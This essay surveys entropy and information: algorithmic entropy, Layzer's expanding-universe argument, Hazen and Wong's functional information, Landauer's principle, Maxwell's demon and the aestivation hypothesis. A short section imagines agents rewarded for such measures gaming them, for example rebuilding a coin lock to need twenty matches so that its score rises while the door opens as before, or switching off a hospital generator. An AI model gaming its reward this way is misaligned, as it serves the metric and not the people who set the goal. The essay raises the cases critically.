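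For small systems, the choice of language matters a great deal. Twelve gibibytes is about a hundred million times the thousand bits in the row of coins, and a language could have that row built in as a single command. Ebtekar and Hutter exclude such languages by requiring a computer with a microscopic control head, too small to hold much data. They say this argument still needs to be made rigorous.

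Nobody can be sure they have found the shortest program, either. A row of coins with no visible pattern might turn out to be digits of pi, and no general method can rule out such hidden patterns. Ebtekar and Hutter argue that a workable second law requires this limit. If a test could certify that a state had high entropy, a short program could search for such a state and produce it. Running that program in reverse could then erase an existing copy of the state, and entropy would fall with almost no compensating increase elsewhere.

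The choice of cells is a harder problem because smaller cells make descriptions longer. Zurek recommends comparing states at the same resolution and including the description of the grid in the total, so that a grid contrived to fit one state gives no advantage. *The Boltzmann Entropy and Randomness Tests* (2026) makes a similar case for coarse-grained algorithmic entropy, whose values under different divisions into cells all approximate the same underlying quantity.

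Rovelli (2014), in *Why do we remember the past and not the future?*, conjectures that any generic motion of a rich enough system obeys the second law, in either direction of time, for some choice of macroscopic variables. The low entropy of the past might then come from how we interact with the universe, rather than from anything unusual about its early state. If he is right, the growth of the information needed to describe the world depends partly on which macroscopic variables we use.

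### Is it the observer's ignorance that grows?

E. T. Jaynes, who imagined the two kinds of argon, would have started from the last two columns of the table, because he saw entropy as the information an observer lacks. Only the person who looked away has lost track of the coins, so the coins' entropy depends partly on what the observer knows. In his view, the entropy of a gas grows because we gradually lose track of its molecules.

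Zurek names Jaynes and Brillouin as the most influential defenders of this view and objects to it with the example of a broken glass. When a hammer shatters a glass, he says, the glass becomes more disordered, and not because our ignorance has changed. Jaynes's side can reply that "broken" covers far more arrangements than "whole", so someone who hears only that the glass is broken does lack more information. This reply is less convincing when someone has photographed every splinter, because that person lacks hardly any information, yet the glass is as broken as before. Description length gives a more natural answer here, since a list of the splinters' positions is long whether or not anyone has it.

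The person who watched the coins has to store what they learned, and by the thousandth toss the record fills a thousand bits of notebook or memory. Zurek therefore defines physical entropy as the information an observer still lacks plus the description length of the data the observer already holds. In bits, the sum is 1,000 + 0 for the person who looked away, 0 + 1,000 for the person who watched, and 400 + 600 for someone who has inspected 600 of the coins.

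Looking at a random row therefore moves entropy from the coins to the notebook without reducing the total, and erasing the notebook releases heat, which is known as Landauer's principle. But if the coins turned out to alternate between heads and tails, the missing information would fall by a thousand bits and the notes would need only a line, so an engine could extract work that had seemed unavailable.

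The two views differ more sharply in another case. Ebtekar and Hutter imagine a robot that flips a hidden coin to decide whether to drain its own battery. An outsider who averages over the two possibilities will calculate that the robot can do about half a charge's worth of work, but it can do either a full charge's worth or none. The average is a sensible forecast for many such robots but doesn't describe any single one, whereas algorithmic entropy applies to the individual robot.

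The ignorance view better explains why discovering a substance like Jaynes's whifnium is useful. On the description-length view, the two kinds of argon were always different, mixing them always lengthened the exact description, and the discovery only made the difference usable. That is coherent, but an engineer mostly cares about being able to use the difference.

For an ordinary gas, the two sides get almost the same number. Zurek proved that the average description length of a system's possible states is at least the Shannon entropy, and exceeds it by at most the number of bits needed to describe the range of possibilities, plus a constant. According to Ebtekar, describing a macrostate takes on the order of 10³ bits, while the entropy of a visible amount of matter typically exceeds 10²³ bits. The two numbers therefore differ by less than one part in 10²⁰. Zurek remarks that sensible definitions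 of entropy have to agree at equilibrium, because experiments would otherwise have ruled some of them out.

### Noise and records

Description length measures only the present state of the coins, so it stops growing at a thousand bits however long the history gets. After 5,000 tosses, the row shows the last thousand results, and the earlier four thousand are no longer visible. In the baker's map, those earlier results would still exist as digits too small for anyone to read. People who welcome the rise in entropy sometimes describe it as accumulated information, but the row of coins does not build up a record of past tosses as an archive would.

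The bits that do arrive are mostly noise, because the tosses are unconnected with anything else. For a thing to be a record, it has to be correlated with something other than itself. The standard measure is the mutual information between two objects x and y:

I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y)

K(x, y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs both objects, so the formula gives the number of bits saved by describing them together.

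Suppose someone photographs the row of coins after a thousand tosses. The row takes a thousand bits to describe, and so does the pattern in the photograph. Describing both together also takes about a thousand bits, because one copies the other, so their mutual information is a thousand bits. If damage then replaces every coin in the photograph with a random face, the pattern still takes a thousand bits to describe, but the pair now takes two thousand. The mutual information has dropped to zero, and the photograph no longer records how the coins landed.

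Levin also proved that the mutual information between two systems tends not to increase while they do not interact, and that a large increase is as improbable as a large fall in entropy. Any correlation between them must come from an earlier interaction or from their starting states. Ebtekar points out that the second law alone would not guarantee this. If two people in separate rooms each shake a box of a thousand coins, all initially heads up, and end up with the same random row, the entropy of each box rises by a thousand bits, and so does the entropy of the pair. The second law allows this, but Levin's result makes it extremely unlikely.

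This is why records concern the past. Ebtekar notes that weather records cover much of human history, while forecasts fail within about a week. A forecast calculates the future from detailed measurements of the present. A photograph needs no such calculation, but the film must be in a known, blank condition before the shutter opens. *Memory Systems, the Epistemic Arrow of Time, and the Second Law* (Wolpert and Kipper, 2024) similarly distinguishes two types of memory system that can inform us about both the past and the future from a third type that, in every known instance, exploits the second law.

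Rovelli (2020), in *Memory and entropy*, describes the conditions under which such traces form without anyone planning them. He imagines heavy balls flying around a room in which pendulums hang almost still. Now and then a ball hits a pendulum, which swings widely for a while before friction stops it. Anyone who walks in and sees one pendulum swinging can infer a recent collision. This requires the balls to be hotter than the pendulums, meaning that they have more energy on average. Collisions must be rare enough for that difference to last, and the pendulums must settle slowly enough for the trace to last. If balls and pendulums had the same average energy, a collision would be as likely to slow a pendulum as to set it swinging, so the pendulums would hold no memory of past collisions.

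Rovelli also derives a ceiling on the information I that the pendulums can hold:

I < C(T₁ − T₂)² / (kT₁T₂) × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

Here T₁ is the temperature of the balls, T₂ is the temperature of the pendulums, C is the pendulums' heat capacity, t is how long a trace lasts, and τ is how long the whole room takes to reach a common temperature. The ceiling is zero when the two temperatures are equal. For small temperature differences, doubling the difference roughly quadruples the ceiling.

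The ceiling equals the entropy that the collisions produce, divided by k. This is the best evidence for the idea of accumulated information, because traces and entropy build up together in Rovelli's model. But his own explanation reverses that idea. He argues that the information in a memory has to come from somewhere, and since "entropy increase is information loss", the memory draws on the low entropy of the past. The formula also gives only an upper limit, and entropy can rise while a trace is lost. For example, the friction that eventually stops a pendulum turns the last of its motion into heat and erases the trace.

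### The longest description

If a world consists of two rows of a thousand coins and its entropy is as high as possible, describing both rows together takes 2,000 bits. Neither row can need more than about a thousand, so the mutual information between them is at most 1,000 + 1,000 − 2,000, which is zero. Likewise, however a larger world with the longest possible description is divided, no part contains information about the rest. If one did, a program could use that part to describe some of the rest, and the total description would be shorter than the maximum.

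An apparent counterexample is an accurate photograph in a world at maximum entropy, where nothing could identify it as a record. If the photograph is left undamaged and all the coins in the row are tossed again, the photograph and the new row together take 2,000 bits to describe, which is the maximum, and the photograph still shows exactly how the old row looked. A caption, a second print or a witness who remembered taking it could identify it as a record, but each would be correlated with the photograph and would therefore bring the world's entropy below the maximum. Without them, the photograph can't be distinguished from one of a thousand random coin faces. Nor could anyone take a new photograph, since there is no blank film at maximum entropy.

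Bennett later proposed a different quantity, logical depth, for structure that does take time to build up. It measures how long a computer has to run to produce an object from a program close to the shortest one. A row of heads is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A random row is shallow too, because its program is little more than a copy of the row. A genome is deep because a short program that produces it would have to retrace a long evolution. Bennett proved that depth can increase only slowly. Ebtekar and Hutter expect the universe's logical depth to be greatest at some intermediate time, after structures like genomes have formed but before they have decayed into heat.

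## Layzer's expanding universe: order and entropy growing together

The Harvard astronomer David Layzer also thought that information builds up in the universe, but he meant the opposite of entropy by it. Layzer, in *The Arrow of Time* (1975), defines the information in a system as the greatest entropy it could have minus the entropy it does have:

I = H_max − H

This is the same as negentropy. In a closed system of fixed size, H_max never changes, so information falls by exactly as much as entropy rises. Layzer's example is a bottle of perfume opened in a sealed room. At first all the perfume is in one corner, and anyone can discover and use that fact. As the molecules spread and collide, the information about where they started turns into faint correlations between their velocities, which nobody can use.

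Layzer argues that the universe's expansion raises its maximum entropy faster than its actual entropy can increase, so both entropy and information grow. The Information Philosopher's *Evo Devo Universe Scholar Talk* (2025), by a former student of Layzer's, traces the idea to the astronomer Arthur Eddington. In 1934 Eddington suggested that expansion might create new possible states faster than particles could fill them.

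A row of coins can show how this works. Suppose someone has tossed ninety of a hundred coins and the last ten still lie heads up. The entropy is 90 bits out of a possible 100. A second person starts adding heads-up coins to the end of the row faster than the first can toss them.

| | Maximum entropy | Actual entropy | Information in Layzer's sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 100 bits | 90 bits | 10 bits |
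| Later | 1,000 bits | 400 bits | 600 bits |

The entropy has more than quadrupled, and no toss has been undone. But the untouched stretch of the row is now sixty times longer. If new coins stopped arriving, the person tossing would eventually close the gap.

In the universe, different materials cool at different rates, which has the same effect. Layzer's earlier conference paper, *Cosmic Evolution and Thermodynamic Irreversibility*, considers a mixture of gas and radiation that expands so quickly that the two hardly interact. Suppose both start at 4,000 kelvin. When every distance has doubled, the radiation has cooled to half its initial temperature, 2,000 kelvin, and the gas to a quarter, 1,000 kelvin. Neither has gained any entropy. But heat could now flow from the radiation to the gas, which would raise the entropy, so the maximum entropy is now higher than the actual entropy. An engine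 could run on the temperature difference, which didn't exist at the start. If some heat does flow during the expansion, the actual entropy also rises, but more slowly than the maximum.

Layzer connects this growing gap with records of the past, such as craters on the Moon and the layered interiors of old stars. He concedes that most systems that gain information get it from a larger system around them, not directly from the expansion.

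### An early universe in equilibrium

Layzer's account requires the gap to be zero, or nearly zero, at the start. The universe was expanding fastest then, and fast expansion opens the gap, but Layzer argues that the collision rate between particles was higher still. In a universe dominated by radiation, the expansion rate at a hundredth of a given age is a hundred times higher, but the particles are packed a thousand times more densely. Close enough to the beginning, collisions could therefore keep matter and radiation in balance. For this reason, Layzer calls the big bang "an exceedingly gentle process."

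He also assumes that no statistical property of the universe picks out a special place or direction. In an endless line of cells, each occupied or empty at random, any finite pattern turns up infinitely often, so nobody could tell one such line from another with the same average density. Layzer concludes that an infinite universe of this kind has no microscopic information, only statistics. New systems such as stars therefore begin without hidden correlations between their particles, and he uses this to explain why entropy rises in the same direction of time in all of them. The argument fails if the universe is finite or has structure on every scale.

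An early universe in perfect balance has no lumps, so Layzer also had to explain how galaxies formed. He reported that random fluctuations in a hot early universe would have been too small to grow into galaxies, so he preferred a cold one. In his model, the universe froze into solid hydrogen and helium after about fifteen minutes, then shattered as it expanded. The fragments, of roughly planetary mass, gathered into stars and galaxies. He suggested that the microwave radiation that fills the sky came from explosions in young galaxies rather than from a hot early universe. Later measurements of that radiation settled the question in favour of a hot beginning. The example of gas and radiation doesn't depend on the cold model, but it doesn't explain how galaxies formed.

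### The entropy of gravity

Layzer quotes and disagrees with the astronomers Fred Hoyle and Jayant Narlikar, who held that a universe with a big bang has to start far out of balance and "must eventually run down". Gravity is the main reason to think they were right.

Gas in a box has the most entropy when it is spread out evenly. A cloud massive enough for its own gravity to matter can instead raise total entropy by contracting and radiating heat away. Black holes are the extreme case. A black hole with the mass of the Sun has an entropy of about 10⁷⁷ in units of Boltzmann's constant, while the Sun has about 10⁵⁸. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued since the 1970s that the smoothly spread matter of the early universe was therefore extremely far from its maximum entropy, however well its gas and radiation were mixed.

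If Penrose is right, the early maximum in the table should be about a million bits instead of 100. Nearly all of the gap between maximum and actual entropy would then have existed from the beginning, and it would have been shrinking since. Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023), in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, describe this very low-entropy beginning, known as the past hypothesis, as the modern explanation of why time has a direction.

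Physicists have no agreed formula for the entropy of gravity outside black holes, so nobody can calculate the early maximum exactly. Layzer's mechanism also explains why the universe still has nuclear fuel, which gravity does not explain. As the universe cooled, the most stable state for its matter came to be nuclei such as iron. Expansion thinned the matter out within minutes, before it could fuse that far, and left mostly hydrogen. Stars burn that hydrogen today, but gravity had to collect it into stars first, and gravity also collects the matter in Layzer's own cold model. His account therefore explains the leftover fuel better than it explains all the order in the universe.

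### Counting what works

We can't tell what will fill a gap just from knowing that it is 600 bits. The compressed air in a full diving cylinder can do about a megajoule of work, several times the energy released by burning a sparrow, so the cylinder is further from equilibrium than the bird. Ranking the sparrow as the more remarkable object would require a different measure.

The biologist Jack Szostak proposed one in 2003. As Quanta Magazine's *Why Everything in the Universe Turns More Complex* (2025) recounts, he was dissatisfied with description length because it ignores what a molecule does, and many different molecules can do the same job. His functional information is

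I(E) = −log₂ F(E)

where F(E) is the share of all possible configurations that perform a chosen function at least as well as level E.

Suppose a lock takes a tray of ten coins as its key. The lock has a hidden pattern of heads and tails, and its bolt slides back one millimetre for each coin that matches. The tray has 1,024 possible arrangements.

| Coins that match, at least | Arrangements that do this well | Functional information |
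|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 0 bits |
| 5 | 638 | 0.7 bits |
| 8 | 56 | 4.2 bits |
| 9 | 11 | 6.5 bits |
| 10 | 1 | 10 bits |

Someone who turns coins over at random and keeps each change that moves the bolt further will work down the table to the last line. The tray's description length doesn't have to increase along the way. If the hidden pattern is ten heads, the description gets shorter as the tray's functional information increases.

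The figures also depend on what the tray is for. If it only has to hold down a sheet of paper, all 1,024 arrangements work, and each has zero bits.

Szostak measured something similar with short strands of RNA that bind to a target molecule. When he selected the strands that bound best, mutated them and selected again, their functional information rose towards the theoretical maximum. Wong and colleagues calculate that this maximum is 20 bits for a strand of ten units, each of four possible kinds. *Metabolism, information, and viability in a simulated physically-plausible protocell* (2024) reports another calculation, for a simulated primitive cell that needs a strand of genetic material to work. With the strand drawn from 160 candidates, a viable cell required 1.34 bits, which is what the formula gives if 63 of the 160 are good enough. The full set of possible cells was far too large to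 search.

### A second arrow of time

The mineralogist Robert Hazen worked with Szostak in 2007 on a simulation in which computer programs mutated and competed at calculation. Functional information also rose in the simulation, sometimes in sudden jumps. In 2023 Hazen, the astrobiologist Michael Wong and seven colleagues proposed, as a law of nature, that a system's functional information will increase whenever its parts can combine in a great many ways, something keeps producing new combinations, and selection favours some functions over others.

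They mean the law to cover lifeless things as well. About twenty kinds of mineral condensed around ageing stars, and Earth now has more than 5,900. A mineral's function is to last, and the stable arrangements are the ones that remain. Stars and fires last by keeping a process going. Living things do too, but they also benefit from developing new ways to do it, as animals did when they evolved flight.

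Wong and colleagues argue that the second law isn't enough by imagining a universe that starts with the same low entropy as ours but has no attractive forces, or has repulsive forces that overwhelm everything. It obeys the second law throughout as it spreads out smoothly towards equilibrium, but nothing interesting forms. In our universe, obstacles on the way to equilibrium keep Layzer's gap from closing immediately. Hydrogen nuclei repel one another, so they don't all fuse at once, and wood doesn't catch fire in air until something heats it.

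The thought experiment shows that the second law alone does not produce complexity. But the imaginary universe has different forces from ours, and that difference may be a sufficient explanation. Wang Xie (2026), in *宇宙究竟在走向有序还是无序？*, a Chinese newspaper article on whether the universe is heading for order or disorder, reports that Graham Shields, a reviewer in *Nature*, had the same doubt. Shields asked whether local order follows a law of its own or is only an eddy in the general flow of entropy.

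Hazen and Wong expanded the proposal into a 2026 book, *Time's Second Arrow*. In an essay adapted from the book and published by Pioneer Works under the same title, they accept that the universe will probably end in heat death in roughly 10¹⁰⁰ years. Their second arrow is an increase in local order alongside the overall increase in disorder, and they regard it as independent of the second law.

### Objections to the law

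Sara Walker, who helped to develop a rival measure of complexity, told Quanta Magazine that she could not see how an experiment could test the law. Hazen agrees that functional information is impossible to calculate for most physical objects, even in principle, and that nobody can calculate it for a single living cell. He replies that nobody can calculate the exact motions of the asteroid belt either, yet spacecraft get through it using approximations. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an astronomer can check an approximate orbit against the asteroid's observed position, while there is no measured value of a cell's functional information to check an approximation against.

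Wong and colleagues offer one prediction, about Saturn's moon Titan. Sunlight breaks up methane in its atmosphere and releases hydrogen, some of which seems to disappear at the surface. They suggest that acetylene on the ground may have formed graphene, a sheet of carbon that holds hydrogen well. The stored hydrogen could help remake methane and keep the cycle going. NASA's *Dragonfly* mission could look for the graphene. Finding it would be a striking success, but ordinary chemistry might explain it without a new law, since chemists have already grown graphene from acetylene in the laboratory. Evidence that the cycle sustains itself would support the law more strongly.

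Part of the law may also be true by definition. Functional information is defined so that a higher level of performance can never have a lower value. If selection improves how well a fixed set of possible things does a job, functional information for that job therefore goes up by arithmetic. How often such selection happens and how long it continues are still empirical questions. According to Wang, the researcher Hector Zenil calls the law superfluous for a different reason, because the mathematics of short programs already predicts that simple, modular structures will appear often.

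The evolutionary biologist Michael Lynch attacks it on that point. In *Complexity myths and the misappropriation of evolutionary theory* (2025), he complains that physicists, chemists and geologists have announced new principles of evolution without learning the existing theory. In passages quoted by Why Evolution Is True's *Michael Lynch takes apart two attempts to forge new evolutionary "laws"* (2025), he points out that parasites typically evolve simpler genomes. Plants, animals and other organisms with complex cells also have more elaborate machinery for making proteins than bacteria do, but it is no faster or more accurate. Lynch thinks such complexity accumulates in small populations because selection there is too weak to remove it. Jerry Coyne, who writes the blog, agrees with most of this but thinks Lynch understates how many lineages have become more complex.

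The 2023 paper had already allowed for parasites. A tapeworm can lose its gut while getting better at living inside a host, and its functional information for that way of life may rise even though it has fewer parts. Parasites therefore don't contradict the law, but the law no longer predicts that organisms will become more complex in the ordinary sense. If Lynch is right about small populations, some of the complexity that impressed Hazen and Wong did not come from selection for function.

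### Three instructions to an agent

Suppose an agent is given the row of 1,000 coins after 400 of them have been tossed. If it is told to increase description length, it will toss the other 600, so that the row takes 1,000 bits to describe and the gap is zero. If it is told to increase information in Layzer's sense, it will keep those 600 coins from being tossed and perhaps add more, heads up. Either goal could truthfully be described as adding information to the world, but an agent pursuing one would work against an agent pursuing the other.

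Neither instruction is safe to follow alone. The first agent would welcome a fire in a library, for the same reason it would overwrite Floridi's unique archive with random digits. The second would try to put the fire out, but it would also have a reason to switch off a hospital's generator, because burning fuel narrows the gap. People want most low-entropy things so they can use them, and using them raises entropy.

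An agent told to increase functional information also needs to be told which function. In a Nautilus interview, *Time Brings Order to the Universe* (2026), Wong says that a coffee cup has vastly different functional information as a cup than as a paperweight. He and his colleagues rightly insist that this isn't subjective, because the amount is a matter of fact once the function and surroundings are specified.

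In medicine, people would sometimes want functional information to fall. Several drugs target a protein that HIV needs to multiply. *Emergence of functional information from multivariate correlations* (2021) notes that the protein's functional information drops when patients take the drugs and rises again as the virus becomes resistant. *A new perspective on tumor progression* applies selection for function to cancers, where selection may favour the tumour's own growth and survival. *The Role of Selection for Function in Aging and Chronic Diseases* uses the same framework but warns that the word "function" may mislead.

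Hazen and Wong treat persistence as the basic function, but tumours and viruses persist too, so it isn't a neutral choice, and they don't claim that it is. In *Reply to Root-Bernstein*, Wong, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) answer a critic who had called their model human-centred, and they deny having said that there is "any objective moral value" in more functional information. Hazen also told Nautilus that the process has no purpose or end point. The book is warmer, and suggests that the law could be seen as "a law of hope". Its examples are flowers, birdsong, children and music, which readers already had reasons to care about.

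More functional information is not necessarily better, even when the function is well chosen. The owner of the coin lock wants the door to open, but an agent rewarded for each bit could rebuild the lock to need twenty matching coins instead of ten. Only about one arrangement in a million would then open it, so the functional information would rise from 10 bits to 20, and the door would open just as before.

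## Low entropy as a resource: Maxwell's demon and the proposal to wait for a colder universe

An agent that had no interest in description length, Layzer's gap or functional information would still need low entropy, because it can force one part of the world into a chosen state only by using up low entropy somewhere else. This is true whatever the agent's goal, so a hospital generator and an arsonist's match both use up low entropy. Physicists came to see this through a long argument about Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that seemed to lower entropy without using up low entropy anywhere else.

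### Maxwell's demon

In 1867 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a box of gas divided by a wall with a small door in it. A tiny creature that can see single molecules operates the door. It lets fast molecules through in one direction and slow ones in the other, so one side grows hot and the other cold, and an engine could run on the difference. Opening a light, frictionless door takes almost no work. The creature, known as Maxwell's demon, therefore seems to lower the entropy of the gas without raising it anywhere else.

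The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard reduced the puzzle to a single molecule in 1929. His engine is a tube in a warm room, with the molecule flying about inside, and it works in four steps:

1. Slide a partition into the middle of the tube, which traps the molecule in one half.
2. Find out which half.
3. Push a piston in from the empty end as far as the partition. This takes no work, because nothing resists it.
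4. Remove the partition. The molecule drives the piston back, and draws heat from the room to replace the energy it loses.

The tube is now back in its starting state, and the engine has turned up to kT ln 2 of heat into work, where T is the temperature of the room. Repeating the cycle would turn heat from a single room into work indefinitely, which the second law forbids. Szilard concluded that finding out where the molecule is must produce at least as much entropy as the engine removes.

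Most later physicists think he had the right total entropy increase but attributed it to the wrong step. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that a computer has to give off heat when it erases information. His colleague Charles Bennett applied this to the demon in 1982. The demon can in principle observe the molecule without increasing total entropy, provided it has blank memory to record the result. After a hundred cycles its memory holds a hundred random bits, and erasing them gives off heat.

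### What it costs to erase a bit

A bit that someone erases may start as 0 or 1 but always ends as 0. Because the laws of physics are reversible, the difference has to survive somewhere, and it usually ends up in the jostling of nearby molecules. The memory loses k ln 2 of entropy, so the surroundings must gain at least that much. Multiplying by the temperature gives the heat:

E ≥ kT ln 2

Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. Erasing a terabyte at this minimum would take about as much energy as lifting a mosquito one millimetre, and present computers use vastly more.

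Only steps that lose information must dissipate this energy. The futurist Anders Sandberg, interviewed for Clearer Thinking's *Physical limits and the long-term future* (2024), contrasts flipping a bit with an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Flipping a bit can in principle dissipate no energy, because a second flip undoes it. An AND gate loses information because an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs.

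Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can avoid such losses by keeping its intermediate results. Works in Progress gives the example of 3 + 5 = 8. An ordinary computer discards the 3 and the 5, while a reversible one keeps enough to recover them, copies out the 8, and then runs backwards until its memory is blank again. It then needs energy mainly to deal with errors. If a cosmic ray flips a bit, the computer can repair it, but the record of the error is a random bit that it must eventually erase. Sandberg expects error correction to be the main use of energy in computing in the long run.

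*Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference* (2025) uses Landauer's limit to set a ceiling on how fast the human brain could erase bits. The brain runs on roughly 10 watts, enough at body temperature for about 3 × 10²¹ erasures a second. This ceiling applies only to erasures, so it wouldn't limit a brain that computed reversibly.

Critics of Landauer's principle include the philosopher of science Norton (2019), whose *A Hot Mess* defends a "no-go" result about molecular-scale processes, where thermal fluctuations disrupt every step. He argues that a step must create more entropy than Landauer's minimum to finish reliably, so an account that counts only erasure omits most of the entropy created. Experimenters have come close to the minimum by erasing very slowly, as Antoine Bérut and colleagues did in 2012 with a glass bead in a laser trap. The dispute makes little difference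 to an agent's need for low entropy, because Norton's demon would have to create even more entropy than Bennett's.

### Optimisation measured in bits

A demon that gathers a gas on one side of a box is steering the world towards an outcome. In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure how strongly an agent steers. List the possible outcomes, count those that the agent would like at least as much as the one it got, and take

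optimisation = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all possible outcomes)

The formula has the same form as Szostak's functional information, with an agent's preferences in place of a chosen function.

A box of a hundred Szilard tubes with their partitions in place has 2^100 possible arrangements, because each molecule is in either the left or the right half of its tube. An agent that wants every molecule on the left scores 100 bits if it succeeds. If it gets only 95 of them there, about 79 million arrangements are at least as good, and it scores 73.8 bits. An agent that wants one particular jumble of lefts and rights would also score 100 bits for getting it. The score therefore depends on how few arrangements are at least as good for the agent as the one it achieves, whether or not that arrangement looks orderly.

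A high score also doesn't always mean that entropy has fallen. A chess player who forces checkmate from the standard starting position has steered the game a long way, but everyone knew where the pieces stood at the start. A 2025 post on the forum LessWrong by Daniel C, who has worked with Ebtekar on algorithmic entropy, connects optimisation more closely to physics. It describes an optimising agent as one that brings a system to the same few final states from many different starting states. A builder, for example, produces the house in the plans whether the bricks arrive in one heap or six. The system's entropy falls because someone can predict its final state without knowing its starting state.

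Reversible laws don't let the world as a whole behave like this. If you can't tell from the finished house how the bricks were first arranged, that information must be somewhere else. Daniel C distinguishes three ways for an agent to deal with it, and the box of tubes can illustrate all three.

### Three ways to fill the left half of a box

The agent can get all hundred molecules on the left, as it wants, by exporting heat. It removes the partitions, slowly pushes a piston into each tube from the right-hand end to the middle, and puts the partitions back. It never needs to know where any molecule was. At 300 kelvin the pushing takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which goes into the room as heat and raises the room's entropy by a hundred bits or more. Refrigerators and nearly everything else people build also work by exporting heat.

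The agent can also record the information in its memory, as Maxwell's demon does. It leaves the partitions in, looks into each tube, writes "left" or "right", and turns the tube end for end if the molecule was on the right. Turning a tube requires no minimum amount of energy. Every molecule is now on the left, and no one could restore the original arrangement without the agent's notes, which fill a hundred bits of previously blank memory.

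If the agent already has an accurate list of where the molecules in the box are, perhaps because it filled the tubes itself, it can turn the tubes marked "right" on the list without recording anything new or warming anything.

| Method | Entropy of the box | Entropy of the memory | Box and memory together | Entropy added to the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export heat | 100 → 0 bits | 0 → 0 bits | 100 → 0 bits | at least 100 bits |
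| Absorb into memory | 100 → 0 bits | 0 → 100 bits | 100 → 100 bits | 0 bits |
| Use shared information | 100 → 0 bits | 100 → 100 bits | 100 → 100 bits | 0 bits |

In the last line, the list is a copy of the box, as the photograph was of the coins, so the two together start with only a hundred bits. Afterwards the list is just as long but matches nothing, so the agent can't use it again. Daniel C points out that the demon's method is the same with an extra step, since the demon first makes the copy and then uses it.

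He presents shared information as a way to lower entropy in one place without raising it in another. That is correct, but the agent first had to make its list. Yudkowsky's *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition*, also from 2008, compares minds to heat engines because a mind has to interact physically with a thing to know about it. When the agent made the list, it filled a hundred bits of blank memory. Fuel, blank memory and accurate knowledge are all forms of negentropy, and the agent has to use up one of them to put the box in order.

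A clever agent can sometimes use less memory by shortening records that have a simple pattern, like the notes on the alternating coins. Daniel C adds that this can also reduce waste heat, but only if the agent finds the pattern before the heat mixes with its surroundings.

Low entropy is useful to an agent even if the agent doesn't value order. An agent that wanted to maximize the entropy of the universe would need a working memory, tools and fuel to reach distant stars and speed up their decay. It would therefore have reason to protect its own low entropy until nearly everything else had decayed.

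### Bostrom's empty rooms

If all agents draw on negentropy, it matters that the supply is shrinking while nobody uses it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this case in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), comparing the stars to lamps that light and heat empty rooms. He estimates that our local supercluster of galaxies has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, 10²³ people could be alive at once, and every century of delay in settling the stars would lose about that many potential lives, or more than ten trillion a second.

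He concludes that a utilitarian, someone who wants the greatest total well-being, should put safety before speed. The galaxies will last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would use up less than one per cent of the time available. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth more than avoiding that delay. In his argument, negentropy is what future people would live on, and he counts the loss in lives.

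Starlight may also be a smaller loss than it looks. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculate that a star turns less than a thousandth of its mass into radiation over its lifetime. A civilisation able to convert matter into energy by other means could therefore let the stars burn and still have almost all the fuel. The expansion of the universe is a more serious problem because it carries matter out of reach. Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that other clusters of galaxies will be unreachable in a few hundred billion years.

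### Waiting for the sky to cool

Sandberg and his colleagues go further and argue that a civilisation with its fuel secured has a reason to wait before using it. According to Landauer's formula, erasing a bit takes less energy in colder surroundings. The coldest surroundings available on a large scale are the sky, where microwave radiation left over from the early universe has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin. This radiation cools exponentially as the universe expands, and after about 1.4 trillion years it will fall below 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. The expansion itself keeps the surroundings from getting any colder than that, so waiting longer brings no further gain.

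| Surroundings | Minimum energy to erase a bit | Bits erased per joule |
|---|---|---|
| A room, 300 K | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J | 3.5 × 10²⁰ |
| The sky today, 2.7 K | 2.6 × 10⁻²³ J | 3.9 × 10²² |
| The sky in about 270 billion years, 10⁻⁸ K | 9.6 × 10⁻³² J | 1.0 × 10³¹ |
| The sky at its coldest, 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ J | 3.9 × 10⁵² |

The last figure is about 10³⁰ times today's. With that gain, the Earth's mass alone, converted to energy and used at the end, would power more computation than the whole observable universe would if converted now.

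Sandberg and colleagues use this to explain why nobody has seen any aliens. They suggest that old civilisations may have gathered what they needed and gone dormant until the universe cools, which they call aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer. For this explanation to work, some civilisations must have arisen long before ours, spread widely, learned to coordinate and kept control of their territory, and their dormancy must be hard to detect.

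The full gain of 10³⁰ would be hard to achieve, because near the floor temperature a civilisation the size of a supercluster would need about a hundred quadrillion years to radiate away the heat from a single erasure. The paper's more realistic version runs at 10⁻⁸ kelvin, because below that temperature stored bits go wrong mainly through quantum tunnelling, which further cooling doesn't prevent. Such a civilisation would use about as much power as a large power station does today and erase some 10⁹³ bits in all. By the figures in the table, its gain over today is a factor of about 270 million, more than twenty powers of ten below the full gain. Achieving even this would take around 10⁴⁴ years, and matter may not last that long.

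The science-fiction writer David Brin objected in Gizmodo that a sleeping civilisation gives up all the computing it could have done while the universe was warm. Sandberg replied that it can't use the same energy both now and later. If the supply of energy is fixed, every joule used today would have powered far more computing later, so the civilisation loses nothing by sleeping through the warm years.

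### Can entropy go somewhere other than the sky?

Sandberg's reply to Brin assumes that spending energy early uses it up. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) deny this in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*. Bennett is the physicist who explained the demon. They accept Landauer's principle but dispute the assumption that the entropy from erased bits has to go into the background radiation.

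They first build a model in which Sandberg's conclusion is correct. A civilisation has a memory full of random bits and a source of energy that can do work but can't absorb entropy. It can only move the entropy to the sky, so erasing each bit takes kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the sky's temperature. A civilisation that waits for the sky to cool can therefore erase more bits with the same energy. But real stores of energy can usually absorb entropy too, because anything not yet in equilibrium can take in more.

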